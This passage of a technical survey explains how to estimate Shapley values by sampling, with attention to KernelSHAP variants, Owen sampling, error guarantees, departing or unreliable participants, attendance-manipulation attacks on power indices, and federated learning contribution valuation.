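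One fits a model whose Shapley values are easy to compute exactly, such as a sum of individual amounts or a set of decision trees, and then estimates the remainder from sampled coalitions. A poor model leaves a large remainder, and hence a large variance, but the estimate stays unbiased as long as different coalitions are used to fit the model and to estimate the remainder. To avoid wasting data, one can split the sample in two, fit a model on each half, correct it with the other half, and average the two results.

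In the square game, subtracting the predictions of a model with a value of 100 for every player reduces the standard deviation of the worths from 3,000 to about 750, and their variance to about a sixteenth.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the other coalition methods also subtract a model, usually without computing it explicitly. Once the number of evaluations is well above n, each method's average squared error is close to the variance of a weighted remainder, divided by the number of evaluations. The methods then differ only in which coalitions they draw and what they subtract.

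| Method | Coalition sizes drawn | What it subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | Mostly very small and very large | Nothing |
| KernelSHAP | Mostly very small and very large | Best sum of individual amounts |
| Leverage SHAP | All equally often | Best sum of individual amounts |
| Stratified SVARM | Mostly small and large | Average worth for each size, with and without the player |
| Adalina | Between KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP | Average worth |
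| EASE | Learned from a pilot sample | Model fitted to minimize the error |

Unbiased KernelSHAP replaces KernelSHAP's regression with a weighted average. Liu and colleagues' method, EASE, uses 20% of the evaluations for a pilot and then draws more coalitions of the sizes where its model fits badly.

*Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) introduces a method that draws coalition size s with probability proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)) and subtracts the running average of the worths it has seen, so it stores only a few numbers per player. The paper also shows that, once the average worth has been subtracted, evaluating each coalition together with its complement helps when their worths tend to be high or low together. In a majority vote without ties, one worth is always high and the other low, so pairing makes the estimate worse, just as reversing an order does.

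### Drawing players with a common probability

Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 that the Shapley value can also be written as an integral. Suppose every player other than i joins a coalition independently with probability q, and let g(q) be i's expected contribution to that coalition. Then φ_i is the average of g(q) over all q from 0 to 1. To see why, give each player a random arrival time between 0 and 1, which puts the players in a random order. If i arrives at time q, each of the others has already arrived with probability q.

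Okhrati and Lipani's Owen sampling (2021) evaluates g on an evenly spaced grid of probabilities that includes 0 and 1. Pollmann and Staudacher (2026), in *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values*, prove that this makes the estimate biased. In their example, three players decide by majority, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. A player is decisive if exactly one of the other two has joined, which has probability 2q(1 − q) when each joins with probability q. On the grid 0, 1/2, 1, this probability is 0, 1/2 and 0, so the expected estimate is 1/6, half the true value, because the two end points get too much weight. A grid of 11 points gives 0.30 and one of 101 points gives 0.33, but drawing more coalitions at each point of a fixed grid doesn't remove the bias.

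Drawing q at random removes it. Pollmann and Staudacher show that this is equivalent to drawing coalitions with the weights of the coalition formula, and their variance formula gives σ²/m for m draws, the same as for m random orders. Each draw requires n + 1 evaluations, since one has to add or remove each player in turn, while a walk takes only n − 1 new ones. Random q therefore has no advantage over permutation sampling when one wants every player's value.

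In their tests on five games with 8 to 100 players, the biased version was more accurate than random q because its evenly spaced probabilities reduce the variance. They remove the bias but keep the lower variance by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into equal slices and drawing one random q from each. This version was about as accurate as the biased one. Stratifying directly by coalition size did best in all five games, but with 100 players it took about 70,000 evaluations before most runs had an observation for every player and size.

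### Evaluations needed for the same error

To compare the guarantees, we use Li and colleagues' measure, the total error, which is the square root of the sum of all players' squared errors. They require it to stay below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 players, a total error of 0.1 corresponds to a typical error of 0.01 per player.

They prove that Adalina needs on the order of (n/ε²) log(1/δ) evaluations if the worths stay within fixed limits. Earlier proofs bounded each player's error separately and added up the failure probabilities, which introduced an extra factor of log n. Li and colleagues avoid this by using an inequality that bounds all the errors together. Unbiased KernelSHAP achieves the same order with Adalina's choice of coalition sizes, but its original sizes and those of leverage-score sampling add a factor of log n. In practice the difference is modest. The formulas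 imply about 26% more evaluations with 100 players and twice as many with 10,000.

Li and colleagues don't include permutation sampling, but their inequality applies to it too, because each walk gives an independent list of n contributions. If σ_total² is an upper limit on the average sum of squares in that list, the number of orders needed is

m ≥ 4σ_total² ln(2/δ)/ε²

Suppose all worths lie between 0 and 1. If adding players never lowers the worth, the contributions in a walk are zero or positive and add up to at most 1, so their squares also add up to at most 1. We can then set σ_total² to 1, and 1,476 orders are enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If the worth can fall as well as rise, it could change by 1 at every step, and the squares could add up to n.

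| Method | Games covered | Evaluations grow like | Enough for 100 players, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Adding players never lowers the worth | n log(1/δ)/ε² | 146,000 |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP with Adalina's sizes | All | n log(1/δ)/ε² | 300,000 |
| SVARM | All | n log n/(δε²) | 1.04 million |
| Adalina | All | n log(1/δ)/ε² | 3.2 million |
| Permutation sampling | All | n² log(1/δ)/ε² | 14.6 million |

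The KernelSHAP figure assumes that one first subtracts 1/2 from every worth, which changes no Shapley value. SVARM's figure has a factor of 1/δ because it comes from Chebyshev's inequality. Adalina's figure is high because its proof uses looser constants. But unless the average worth is already close to zero, Adalina's average squared error is lower than that of unbiased KernelSHAP with the same sizes, except for a small term that shrinks quickly.

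These are worst-case guarantees, and the ranking can differ in a particular game. Permutation sampling is accurate when each player changes the worth only a little, while Leverage SHAP is accurate when a sum of individual amounts predicts the worths well. In the square game, the error formula of Liu and colleagues gives Leverage SHAP 50 times the average squared error of permutation sampling for the same number of evaluations. In the pairs game, where worth is half the number of members, rounded down, Leverage SHAP has a seventeenth of the squared error of permutation sampling. Assigning 1/2 to each player predicts every worth in that game to within 1/2, but a player's contribution is always 0 or 1, depending on the order. Both figures are for sampling without pairs. Pairing coalitions with their complements, or orders with their reverses, makes both methods exact in both games.

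### Head-to-head tests

Kolpaczki and colleagues compared their methods with permutation sampling and KernelSHAP, repeating each run 100 times. On artificial games such as the runway and shoes games, Stratified SVARM was clearly more accurate than both, and plain SVARM rarely matched it. On three tasks that involved explaining a model's prediction, a version of Stratified SVARM that never draws the same coalition twice was about as accurate as KernelSHAP, and both were more accurate than all the other methods. However, these tasks had only 14 players, so 16,384 evaluations would have given exact values.

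On average over eight data sets with 4 to 101 features, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimized KernelSHAP in the widely used SHAP library. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* illustrates the difference with five evaluations per player, enough for about five random orders. The advantage was largest when there were few evaluations per player or the worths were noisy.

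Li and colleagues tested Adalina on twelve data sets with 32 to 3,072 features. They allowed 1,000 evaluations per player on most data sets, 100 on two and 20 on the largest. Adalina did consistently well on related values that weight coalition sizes differently, but for the Shapley value, unbiased KernelSHAP was sometimes much more accurate. The version of KernelSHAP they tested can subtract an amount proportional to a coalition's size, which often predicts the coalition's worth better than a constant does.

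Liu and colleagues made the broadest comparison, which includes permutation sampling, KernelSHAP and regression adjustment. Their artificial games have 40 players, and a coalition earns a positive or negative amount for each of many groups it fully contains. Two versions of EASE had the lowest errors for the Shapley value, averaged over budgets from 80 to 4,000 evaluations per player.

They also ran six tests on real data with 16 to 101 players and up to 200 evaluations per player. In one, the players are the 50 US states, each supplying 500 people's records to a model that predicts incomes in Pennsylvania. In all six tests, EASE had the lowest error over most of the range of evaluation counts. On the three tests with tabular medical and crime data, the older regression-adjusted method came close, probably because a simple model already accounted for most of the worth. Evaluations took up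 most of the running time in the three tests that Liu and colleagues timed, so fitting the models added little time.

### What permutation sampling keeps

Permutation sampling needs no weights, model or separate averages for each coalition size, so it is easier to implement correctly. Its estimates always add up to v(N), as do those of KernelSHAP and Adalina. Estimates from SVARM and Owen sampling don't always do so, but one can correct them by dividing the difference equally among the players. This never increases the total squared error, because it moves the estimates to the nearest set of values that adds up to v(N).

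Error bars are also easier to compute with sampled orders, because they come directly from the spread of a player's contributions, and Hoeffding's rule applies without changes. A regression produces one set of estimates from the whole sample, so its error bars require either a large-sample formula or several separate runs. Stored walks can also be partly reused when the set of players changes.

One can choose between sampling orders and sampling coalitions after a pilot of 50 orders. A random order passes through one random coalition of each size, so the pilot's coalitions have the same distribution as Leverage SHAP's draws, and one can fit the regression to their stored worths without new evaluations. If the sum of individual amounts predicts the worths closely while the players' contributions vary widely from order to order, it is better to use the remaining evaluations on coalitions. If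 the predictions are poor and the contributions are steady, it is better to keep sampling orders.

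## When a participant leaves or may not turn up

The methods so far, whether they sample orders or coalitions, assume that the same players take part throughout. When one player leaves, the others' values usually change. If C leaves the glove game, B becomes the only owner of a right glove, so A's value falls from 2/3 to 1/2 and B's rises from 1/6 to 1/2. One therefore has to decide which game's values to estimate before correcting the sample.

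### Three games to choose from

| Game | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Subgame without C | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| C turns up with probability 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The original game is the right target if C has already delivered something the others keep using, such as a finished piece of work. The subgame, which is the same game restricted to the remaining players, fits cases where C's contribution disappears when C leaves. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable Data Valuation Meets the Right to Be Forgotten in Model Markets*, consider people who sell personal data for training models and can later demand its deletion under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. After a deletion, the earlier values no longer describe the data the model uses.

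The third game suits contracts that fix payments before anyone knows who will stay. In *DeRDaVa*, Tian, Sim and colleagues (2023) argue for this approach in data valuation, because recomputing the values after every exit takes a lot of computation and could force people to return money. If the three glove owners had divided $30 million, A and C would each return $5 million when C left, and B would receive another $10 million.

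In their method, the model owner estimates in advance how likely each data source is to stay, for example from surveys or past behaviour. Two sources that add the same amount to every coalition then get different values if one is more likely to stay, as B and C do in the last row of the table. B is worth more, and A less, whenever C is away, so multiplying each original value by the player's probability of staying gives the wrong answer. The results would be 2/3, 1/6 and 0.10, which add up to 0.93, although A and B always turn up and together always produce 1.

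### Balanced contributions

A loses 1/6 when C leaves. If A left instead, C would also lose 1/6, because a right glove is worth nothing without a left one. B and C each gain 1/3 if the other leaves. This symmetry is called balanced contributions. For any two players i and j, i's value changes by the same amount if j leaves as j's would if i left. Roger Myerson proved in 1980 that the Shapley value is the only efficient rule with this property.

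Efficiency and balance are enough to work out the glove values. In the subgame of A and B, each must gain equally from the other's presence, so they split the 1 evenly. The same is true of A and C, while B and C produce nothing together. With all three present, A's value must exceed 1/2 by as much as C's exceeds zero, and B and C must have equal values. Since the three values add up to 1, B and C get 1/6 each and A gets 2/3.

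A formula in *Dynamic Shapley Value Computation* by Zhang, Xia and colleagues shows why the property holds in every game. The change in i's value when j joins is a weighted sum, over all coalitions S that contain neither of them, of

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

Swapping i and j leaves this expression unchanged, so each player gains or loses the same amount from the other's presence. This amount is positive when the two players add more together than separately, like a left and a right glove, and negative when one can replace the other.

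### What a pooled average estimates

Suppose one plans to sample 100 orders of the glove game and C leaves after 60. The other 40 orders contain only A and B. The simplest procedure is to divide every player's total by 100, with C scoring zero in the missed orders. The expected estimates are then:

- A: 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.60
- B: 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.30
- C: 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.10

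These are the values of the third game in the table, which is an example of a reliability extension. In a reliability extension, each player i turns up only with probability r_i, and a coalition is worth its expected worth. We can derive the match from additivity. With r_C = 0.6 and the other two players certain to come, a coalition S is worth

0.6 × v(S) + 0.4 × v(S without C)

The second term describes a game in which C never adds anything, so C's value there is zero. A and B have their subgame values, because removing a null player from an order doesn't change anyone else's contribution. Adding the values of the two parts gives the three sums above.

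The pooled average is therefore an unbiased estimate for a game that nobody intended to evaluate. The probability of 0.6 depends on when C left the computation, not on how reliable C is. If the plan had been for 1,000 orders, the same exit would have given r_C = 0.06. Further sampling moves the estimates slowly towards the subgame's Shapley values, and B's expected estimate comes within 0.01 of 1/2 only after 2,000 orders in all.

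Dividing C's total by the 60 orders that C attended gives C an expected 1/6, but the three estimates then add up to 1.067. If the players were dividing $30 million, their shares would exceed it by $2 million. Scaling all three estimates down so that they add up to 1 gives 0.56, 0.28 and 0.16, which match none of the three games.

If the original game is the target, the first 60 orders are a valid sample on their own, and more can be added as long as coalitions that include C can still be evaluated.

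### Deleting the leaver from stored orders

For the subgame, we can keep all 100 orders by deleting C from the first 60. The shortened orders are still uniformly random, because each order of the remaining n − 1 players comes from exactly n orders of all n players, one for each position C could have had. This holds provided that C's decision to leave had nothing to do with the sample.

Many of the stored worths remain valid too. If C was in position p, the coalitions before that position never included C, so only the n − p later ones need a new evaluation. Every position is equally likely, so by our calculation a shortened order takes (n − 1)/2 new evaluations on average, compared with n − 1 for a fresh one. With 100 players and 1,000 stored orders, that is an average of 49,500 evaluations instead of 99,000.

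The table applies this repair to the five glove orders from the second section.

| Stored order | Without C | Coalitions to re-evaluate | Player who adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, B | none | B |
| B, A, C | B, A | none | A |
| C, A, B | A, B | A alone; A and B | B |
| A, C, B | A, B | A and B | B |
| B, C, A | B, A | A and B | A |

The new estimates are 2/5 for A and 3/5 for B, as close to 1/2 as is possible with five orders. Even the four re-evaluations are unnecessary in such a small game, because the first stored walk already contains both worths.

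The saving in time can be less than half, because the coalitions to re-evaluate tend to be the larger ones. If the time to train a model is proportional to the number of players in the coalition, we find that a shortened order takes about two-thirds as long as a fresh one. The saving also shrinks when several players leave, since only the worths before the first leaver in the order remain valid. If five players out of 100 leave, a shortened order needs 79 new evaluations on average, compared with 95 for a fresh one.

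Deleting C from an order and its reverse leaves two orders that are still reverses of each other. Deleting C from a full set of rotations makes the set less balanced, because two of the n shortened orders are then identical.

Zhang and colleagues also describe an update that needs no new evaluations, because it uses only the contributions that each remaining player made before the leaver arrived. A player who came early is more likely to have preceded the leaver, so the update gives more weight to contributions in later positions. We derive a weight of n/(n − j) for position j. The published algorithm uses (n − 1)/(n − j), which makes every value too low, at (n − 1)/n of the correct value. With all six glove orders, the published weights would give A and B 1/3 each instead of 1/2.

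The corrected version is unbiased but noisy. In the five-order example, it gives A and B 0.6 each, for a total of 1.2. With 100 players, a given player's contribution in position 99 counts only when the leaver came last, and the two hold those positions in one order out of 9,900. The method makes sense when evaluations take a very long time and the stored sample is large. In a test with 10,000 data points and 100 orders, it took 327 seconds, while sampling again took about 21,000.

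### Updating values when players come and go

When a player joins, the pivot algorithm inserts the newcomer at a random place in each stored order. Players before that place keep their contributions, and the algorithm computes new ones only for the newcomer and the players after it. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Computing Shapley Values for Dynamic Data* that this halves the computation time in expectation.

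Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm by adding one flower to a training set of 100 from the Iris dataset, a standard collection of flower measurements. With equal numbers of stored and new orders, a version that draws fresh orders for the second part had an average squared error of 2.36 × 10⁻⁶, about the same as the 2.48 × 10⁻⁶ from an entirely new sample. Using 25 times as many stored orders reduced the error to 0.30 × 10⁻⁶. The method is therefore useful for anyone who can do a long run in advance and needs quick updates later, although on 10,000 data points the update took only 13% less time than sampling again.

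The method is less reliable when a second player joins. It then multiplies the stored sums by 2/3, the average probability that a player who came before the first newcomer also comes before the second. But this probability is higher for players near the start of an order, so by our calculation the factor introduces a bias whenever contributions depend on position. This may be why using 25 times as many stored orders lowered the error by 87% after one addition but by only a quarter after two. Storing the contributions separately for each position would let the method use the correct factor for each.

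The delta algorithm estimates the change in each value and adds it to the old value. When C leaves, one draws random orders of the remaining players. At each step, one computes how the arriving player's contribution differs with and without C present, and multiplies the difference by the player's position divided by n. The glove game has two orders to consider:

- In the order A, B, A adds 1 if C is already there and 0 otherwise, so A's change is −1 × 1/3 = −1/3. B adds 0 with C present and 1 without, so B's change is 1 × 2/3 = 2/3.
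- In the order B, A, C's presence makes no difference to either contribution, so both changes are zero.

The averages are −1/6 and 1/3, which are the exact changes in A's and B's values. If the original values are known exactly, the estimate for A has a ninth of the variance it would have with the same number of fresh orders of the subgame.

The delta algorithm takes about twice as many evaluations per order as sampling afresh, because it needs the worth of each coalition both with and without the leaver. The extra computation is worthwhile when one player's exit barely changes what the others contribute. When Zhang and colleagues deleted one flower from a set of 100, the delta algorithm had about a ninth of the squared error of a new sample with the same number of orders. However, any error in the old values carries over, so the estimates can gradually become less accurate over a long series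 of updates.

Some values may need no update when a player leaves. In *Dynamic Shapley Computation*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep a separate set of values for each task, such as one question for a model to answer, and record which training examples affect that task. If the departing example is not among them, the task's values stay the same, just as C's exit from one glove market would change nothing in an unconnected market. Otherwise, one recalculates the game among those few examples. The paper reports that updates for new players need up to a thousand times less computation than before.

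The shortcut is exact only if the same few players determine the task's worth in every coalition. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new example using the most similar training examples, can fail this condition. A distant training example has no effect when all the data are present, but it can decide the label in a coalition that lacks the closer ones. When the condition fails, the shortcut's error in a Shapley value is at most twice its largest error in a worth, as with any fixed error in the worths.

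Preparing for deletions can also change the values. Some developers divide their training data into shards, train a model on each and combine the results, so that a deletion requires retraining only one model. Xia and colleagues value such data with a version of the Shapley value that uses only orders in which the owners of a shard arrive one after another. If A and B formed a shard in the glove game, C would always come first or last and never complete a pair. By our calculation, this grouping would reduce C's value to 0 and give A 3/4 and B 1/4.

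### Leaving at a good moment

A player who can see the running estimates may choose when to leave. Suppose C may quit after one order if it scored 1, and otherwise stays for a second. C scores 1 in the first order with probability 1/6 and leaves with an estimate of 1. If C scores 0, the average over both orders has an expected value of 1/12. C's expected estimate is therefore

1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 1/12 = 17/72

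C's Shapley value is 12/72, so the option to quit raises C's expected estimate by 42%. If the run ends when C quits, this gain lowers the others' expected estimates by the same total amount. We calculate that A's falls from 48/72 to 44/72 and B's from 12/72 to 11/72.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a general formula for this effect:

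bias = −(covariance of the estimate and the number of orders) / (expected number of orders)

C's estimate tends to be high when its run is short, so the covariance is negative, at −55/432. The expected number of orders is 11/6, so the bias is 5/72. Their formula for someone who waits until the first success gives a larger bias. If C could stay until it scored 1 and then quit, its expected estimate would be ln(6)/5, or about 0.36, more than twice its Shapley value. The estimate for a player who quits after low scores is biased downward.

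The bias shrinks as the run gets longer. Suppose C can leave after 100 orders or after 200, and leaves early whenever its estimate is above 1/6. By the normal approximation, this raises C's expected estimate by about 0.007, or 4% of its true value. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) gives conditions under which the average converges to the true value despite such choices. A confidence sequence remains valid no matter when C leaves, although the estimate at its centre is biased.

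The organizer can remove the opportunity by hiding the running estimates until the end. If that isn't possible, the organizer can divide C's total by the planned number of orders instead of the number C attended. Each order C attends has an expected contribution of 1/6, whatever happened before, so C's expected estimate in the two-order example is 11/72 and C no longer gains by quitting early. This is pooling again, and its target is the reliability extension with r_C = 11/12, the fraction of planned orders C is expected to attend. It removes the incentive, but the estimates are then for a slightly different game.

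Reusing stored orders is also unreliable when participants leave strategically. C adds 1 only in the order A, C, B. If C leaves because of that score, deleting C always produces the order A, B, in which B adds 1. B's estimate is then 1, although B's value in the subgame is 1/2. If the estimates may have influenced an exit, it is safer to draw fresh orders for the subgame.

### Sampling with uncertain attendance

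The reliability extension is a reasonable target in its own right when attendance is uncertain. Bachrach, Meir and colleagues introduced it in *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* (2012), with communication networks in mind. The players are links that may fail, and a coalition's worth is the probability that its working links connect a sender to a receiver. In their example, the sender and receiver are connected by a direct link and by a separate path of three links, and each link works half the time. The three-link path is worth 1/8, since all its links must work. Adding the direct link raises the worth to 1 − 7/8 × 1/2 = 9/16.

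Computing such a worth exactly can mean going through every possible set of working links, which is about a billion sets for 30 links. The sampler in the 2012 paper needs only the original game, where one already knows who has turned up. For player i, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random order and note who comes before i.
2. Let i turn up with probability r_i. If i is absent, record a contribution of zero and start the next draw.
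3. Let each player j who comes before i turn up with probability r_j. Call the set of those who do S.
4. Record v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), using the original game.
5. Repeat this m times and average the recorded contributions.

The estimate is unbiased. In any order, i's contribution in the reliability extension is r_i times its expected contribution to the earlier players who turn up, and steps 2 to 4 sample this quantity.

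Hoeffding's rule again gives the error bound. If every contribution in the original game is 0 or 1, uncertain attendance doesn't raise the required number of draws, because each recorded contribution still lies between 0 and 1. For ε = δ = 0.05, that number is still 738. In other games, the range R must include zero, because an absent player contributes zero.

One could instead skip step 2 and multiply the average by r_i. For C, with r_C = 0.6, this lowers the variance of a draw from 0.09 to 0.05. But every draw then takes two evaluations, whereas with step 2 a draw in which C is absent takes none. We calculate that, for the same number of evaluations, skipping step 2 lowers the variance of the estimate by only about 7%.

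A larger saving is possible when one needs every player's value. One can draw at random who turns up, walk through those present in a random order, and give everyone else zero. Each walk provides a contribution for every player. This version is also unbiased, by the additivity argument above, and it works when attendance is not independent. For example, if two players always travel together, one can draw whole attendance lists from past records. A related problem arises in federated learning, where many data owners train one model together and may miss some rounds but return for others.

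More draws do not correct a wrong r_i. In the glove game with A and B certain to come, the values are

- A: 1/2 + r_C/6
- B: 1/2 − r_C/3
- C: r_C/6

If C attended 60 of the last 100 meetings, the estimate of r_C has a standard error of about 0.05. This error alone gives the estimate of B's value a standard error of 0.016, which sampling more orders does not reduce.

Uncertain attendance also affects what the players can bargain for. In the original glove game, any division that gives B or C something is unstable, because A can make a better deal with the other. When C turns up only 60% of the time, A and C together can expect 0.6, so B can demand up to 0.4. Bachrach and colleagues consider games in which every group of players is worth 0 or 1 and adding players never lowers a group's worth. They prove that if such a game has a stable division, so does its reliability extension, whatever the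 attendance probabilities.

### Changing a value through other people's attendance

B has a reason to keep C away, because B's formula gives a value of 1/6 if C is certain to turn up and 1/2 if C is certain not to. Someone who wanted to lower A's value would also keep C away, while someone who wanted to lower B's value would help C attend.

*Attacking Power Indices by Manipulating Player Reliability* (Istrate, Bonchiş and Brînduşescu, 2019) studies how an attacker with a limited budget can reduce one player's value the most. The attacker can change only the other players' probabilities of turning up. A removal attack reduces a player's probability to zero, while a fractional attack can raise or lower it by any amount, using budget in proportion to the change.

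They compare two ways of crediting scientific papers. Under the full-credit rule, a group gets credit for a paper if it includes at least one of the paper's authors, while under the full-obligation rule it must include all of them. When everyone is certain to turn up, both rules give the same Shapley values, because each paper's credit is divided equally among its authors. If a coauthor is absent, the remaining authors' values from the paper rise under full credit and fall to zero under full obligation. The table shows an author's value from a two-author paper worth 1.

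| Rule | Coauthor always present | Coauthor present half the time | Coauthor absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Full obligation | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

Removing coauthors can therefore never lower an author's value under full credit, so an attacker who wants to lower it has to make the coauthors more reliable. Under full obligation, the attacker has to make them less reliable.

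When every paper has two authors, the best fractional attack is easy to find. For each coauthor, the attacker divides the worth of their joint papers with the target by the cost of changing their attendance. The attacker then works down from the highest ratio until the money runs out. A coauthor with joint papers worth 5 and a cost of 1 has a ratio of 5, and so comes before one with joint papers worth 6 and a cost of 3, whose ratio is 2.

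Finding the best removal attack under full obligation is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty comes from papers with several coauthors, where removing one coauthor cancels the whole paper and removing a second gains nothing more from it. The Shapley values are easy to compute in this game, so the only hard part is choosing whom to remove.

That gives little protection in practice, because an attacker doesn't need the best attack. The value lost is the total credit of the cancelled papers, so this is a budgeted maximum coverage problem, for which fast algorithms always achieve at least 63% of the largest possible reduction.

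In a third kind of game, the players are people in a social network, and a coalition's worth is the number of people who belong to it or are directly connected to a member. A person's value depends on the attendance of people up to two steps away. It falls when those people become more likely to attend, because they reach some of the same people. No removal attack can therefore lower it. In a ring where everyone is certain to attend, each person has a value of 1, and if one person drops out, each neighbour's value rises to 4/3.

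A fractional attack sometimes works best on someone who isn't a direct neighbour of the target. Suppose the attacker has already made the target's left-hand neighbour certain to attend. On the right, the direct neighbour attends with probability 0.2 and the person two steps away with probability 0.9. Using the formula that Istrate and colleagues derive for rings, we find that a small increase in the direct neighbour's probability lowers the target's value by 0.37 times that increase. For the person two steps away, the factor is 0.43, so the attacker should raise that person's probability first.

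## Missing participants in federated learning rounds

In federated learning, the data owners, called clients, keep their data and train a shared model in rounds. In each round, a central server sends the current model to clients, who train it further on their own data and send back updates. The server then averages the updates into a new model. Usually only some clients take part in a given round. The server may pick a random subset to reduce communication, and phones and other small devices are often unavailable. Even large organisations have power cuts and software faults. A method for assigning credit therefore usually has to handle absent clients in each round.

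### A Shapley value for each round

Ordinary data valuation would require the clients to train a new model for every coalition. Wang, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning*, avoid this with the federated Shapley value, which the server can compute from updates it already has:

1. The players in a round are the clients who took part in it.
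2. A coalition's worth is the improvement in the model if the server used only that coalition's updates.
3. Each player gets its Shapley value in this game, and absent clients get zero.
4. A client's final value is the sum over all rounds.

Suppose clients A and B have equally useful data. In the first round, either update alone would cut the model's error by 4 points, and the two together cut it by 6. Each client adds 4 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so each is credited with the average, 3. In the second round, B is absent and A's update cuts the error by 2 points. A gets all the credit for that round, so the totals are 5 for A and 3 for B.

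The totals add up to 8, the whole improvement, so efficiency holds. Additivity also holds. Symmetry and the null-player axiom hold only among the clients present in a given round. For example, A and B get equal values in the first round but not overall.

The server has to see each client's update separately. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that this conflicts with secure aggregation, a form of encryption that shows the server only the combined update.

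Wang and colleagues estimate the values in each round by permutation sampling or group testing. If worths lie between 0 and 1 and adding a client can lower or raise them, Hoeffding's rule with ε = δ = 0.05 requires 4,794 orders for a round with ten clients, or about 43,000 evaluations. Evaluating all 1,024 coalitions would give exact values with far fewer evaluations. We calculate that at this accuracy, sampling saves evaluations only with 17 or more clients per round. The guarantee covers each round separately. If the errors are independent across rounds, the standard error of a client's total grows with the square root of the number of rounds attended.

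### Two clients with the same data

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning*, object that two clients with identical data can get very different values because the server happened to pick one of them more often. Their expected values are equal, but that does little to make the valuation fair when the model is trained only once.

Suppose the server picks k of n clients at random in each of T rounds. The probability that it picks client i but not its twin j in a given round is

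p = k(n − k)/(n(n − 1))

Let D be the number of rounds with only i minus the number with only j. Fan and colleagues assume that the credit for attending a round varies around a fixed average. They show that the twins' values differ by at least s times this average with a probability of at least

P(D ≥ s) = the sum, over a from s to T and over all possible b, of [T!/(b! (a + b)! (T − a − 2b)!)] × p^(a + 2b) × (1 − 2p)^(T − a − 2b)

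Here a is the value of D and b is the number of rounds with only j. The published formula has 1 − p where its derivation requires 1 − 2p. With ten clients, three picked per round and ten rounds, the published formula gives probabilities above 1. The corrected formula gives a probability of at least 41% for a gap of one round's average credit and 24% for a gap of two. The twins attend different numbers of rounds in 82% of runs.

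Fan and colleagues tested the same set-up on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with two of the ten clients holding identical images. They trained the model 50 times and estimated a 65% probability that these two clients' values differed by more than half of the larger value.

Unequal attendance explains only part of this. We calculate that if every appearance earned the same credit, the difference would exceed half of the larger value in about 30% of runs and equal exactly half in another 17%. The credit must therefore have varied a lot between appearances. It depends on which other clients are present and how much the model can still improve.

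This also limits the benefit of longer training. If every appearance earns equal credit, the standard deviation of the gap falls from 72% of a client's expected value after 10 rounds to 23% after 100. But if each round improves the model half as much as the one before, the standard deviation stays at about 130% however long training lasts, because the gap depends almost entirely on who attended the first few rounds.

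### Filling in the missing worths

Fan and colleagues correct for absent clients by estimating what they would have contributed. They set up a matrix with a row for each round and a column for each coalition, where each entry is the coalition's worth in that round. The server can compute an entry only if every member of the coalition took part in that round. If three of ten clients took part, the server can compute 8 of the 1,024 entries in the row.

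The missing entries can be estimated if the matrix has low rank, meaning that its rows are combinations of a few common patterns. In the example of A and B, the first row is 4 for A, 4 for B and 6 for both. The second row has only one known entry, 2 for A. If the second row is a multiple of the first, it must be half the first, so the missing entries are 2 for B and 3 for both. Each client then gets 1.5 in the second round and 4.5 in total.

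We can expect low rank because clients with similar data have similar worths, which makes many columns alike, and because the model changes only a little between rounds, which makes neighbouring rows alike. Fan and colleagues prove that, when the loss function is convex and has no sharp changes, the difference between neighbouring rows is limited mainly by how far the model moved. If the model moves only a limited distance in total, a few representative rows are enough to approximate all the others. Under somewhat stronger conditions, the number of patterns needed for a given accuracy grows only like log T and does not depend on the number of clients. Neural networks don't meet these conditions, but a few patterns also dominated when they were tested with ten clients and 100 rounds.

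To fill the gaps, the method gives each round and each coalition a short list of numbers. It predicts an entry by multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the products. It fits the numbers to the known entries, with a penalty on large values. Recommender systems use the same technique to predict how viewers would rate films they haven't seen.

All clients must take part together in at least one round, since the server otherwise has no information about some of them. With ten clients and three per round, this requires as much communication as about four ordinary rounds, but it is the only round that gives the server data on coalitions of four or more clients. These coalitions account for 848 of the 1,024 columns, and one known entry cannot determine a column that mixes several patterns. The penalty determines what the data leave open, so the estimates for large coalitions rely heavily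 on the assumption that their values change across rounds in the same way as those of smaller coalitions.

The full matrix has 2ⁿ columns, too many for more than a few dozen clients. Fan and colleagues therefore sample m orders of all the clients in advance and keep only the columns for coalitions formed by adding clients one at a time in these orders. This leaves at most about mn columns. Each client's value is its average marginal contribution over the sampled orders, computed from the completed matrix and summed over the rounds.

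If the errors in each column add up to at most b over all rounds, a client's value is off by at most 2b, and the values of twins differ by at most 4b. Fan and colleagues give a bound of 4b/n, but by our calculation they omit a factor of n in their proof when summing the coalition weights.

They tested the method on three image data sets and one artificial one:

- Twins' values were closer together than under the federated Shapley value on all four data sets.
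- When ten clients had increasing amounts of noise in their data, the completed values ranked them more accurately, and almost as well as values computed from the full matrix.
- When 10 of 100 clients had 30% of their labels wrong, the completed values were usually better at identifying them. Both methods improved as more clients took part in each round.

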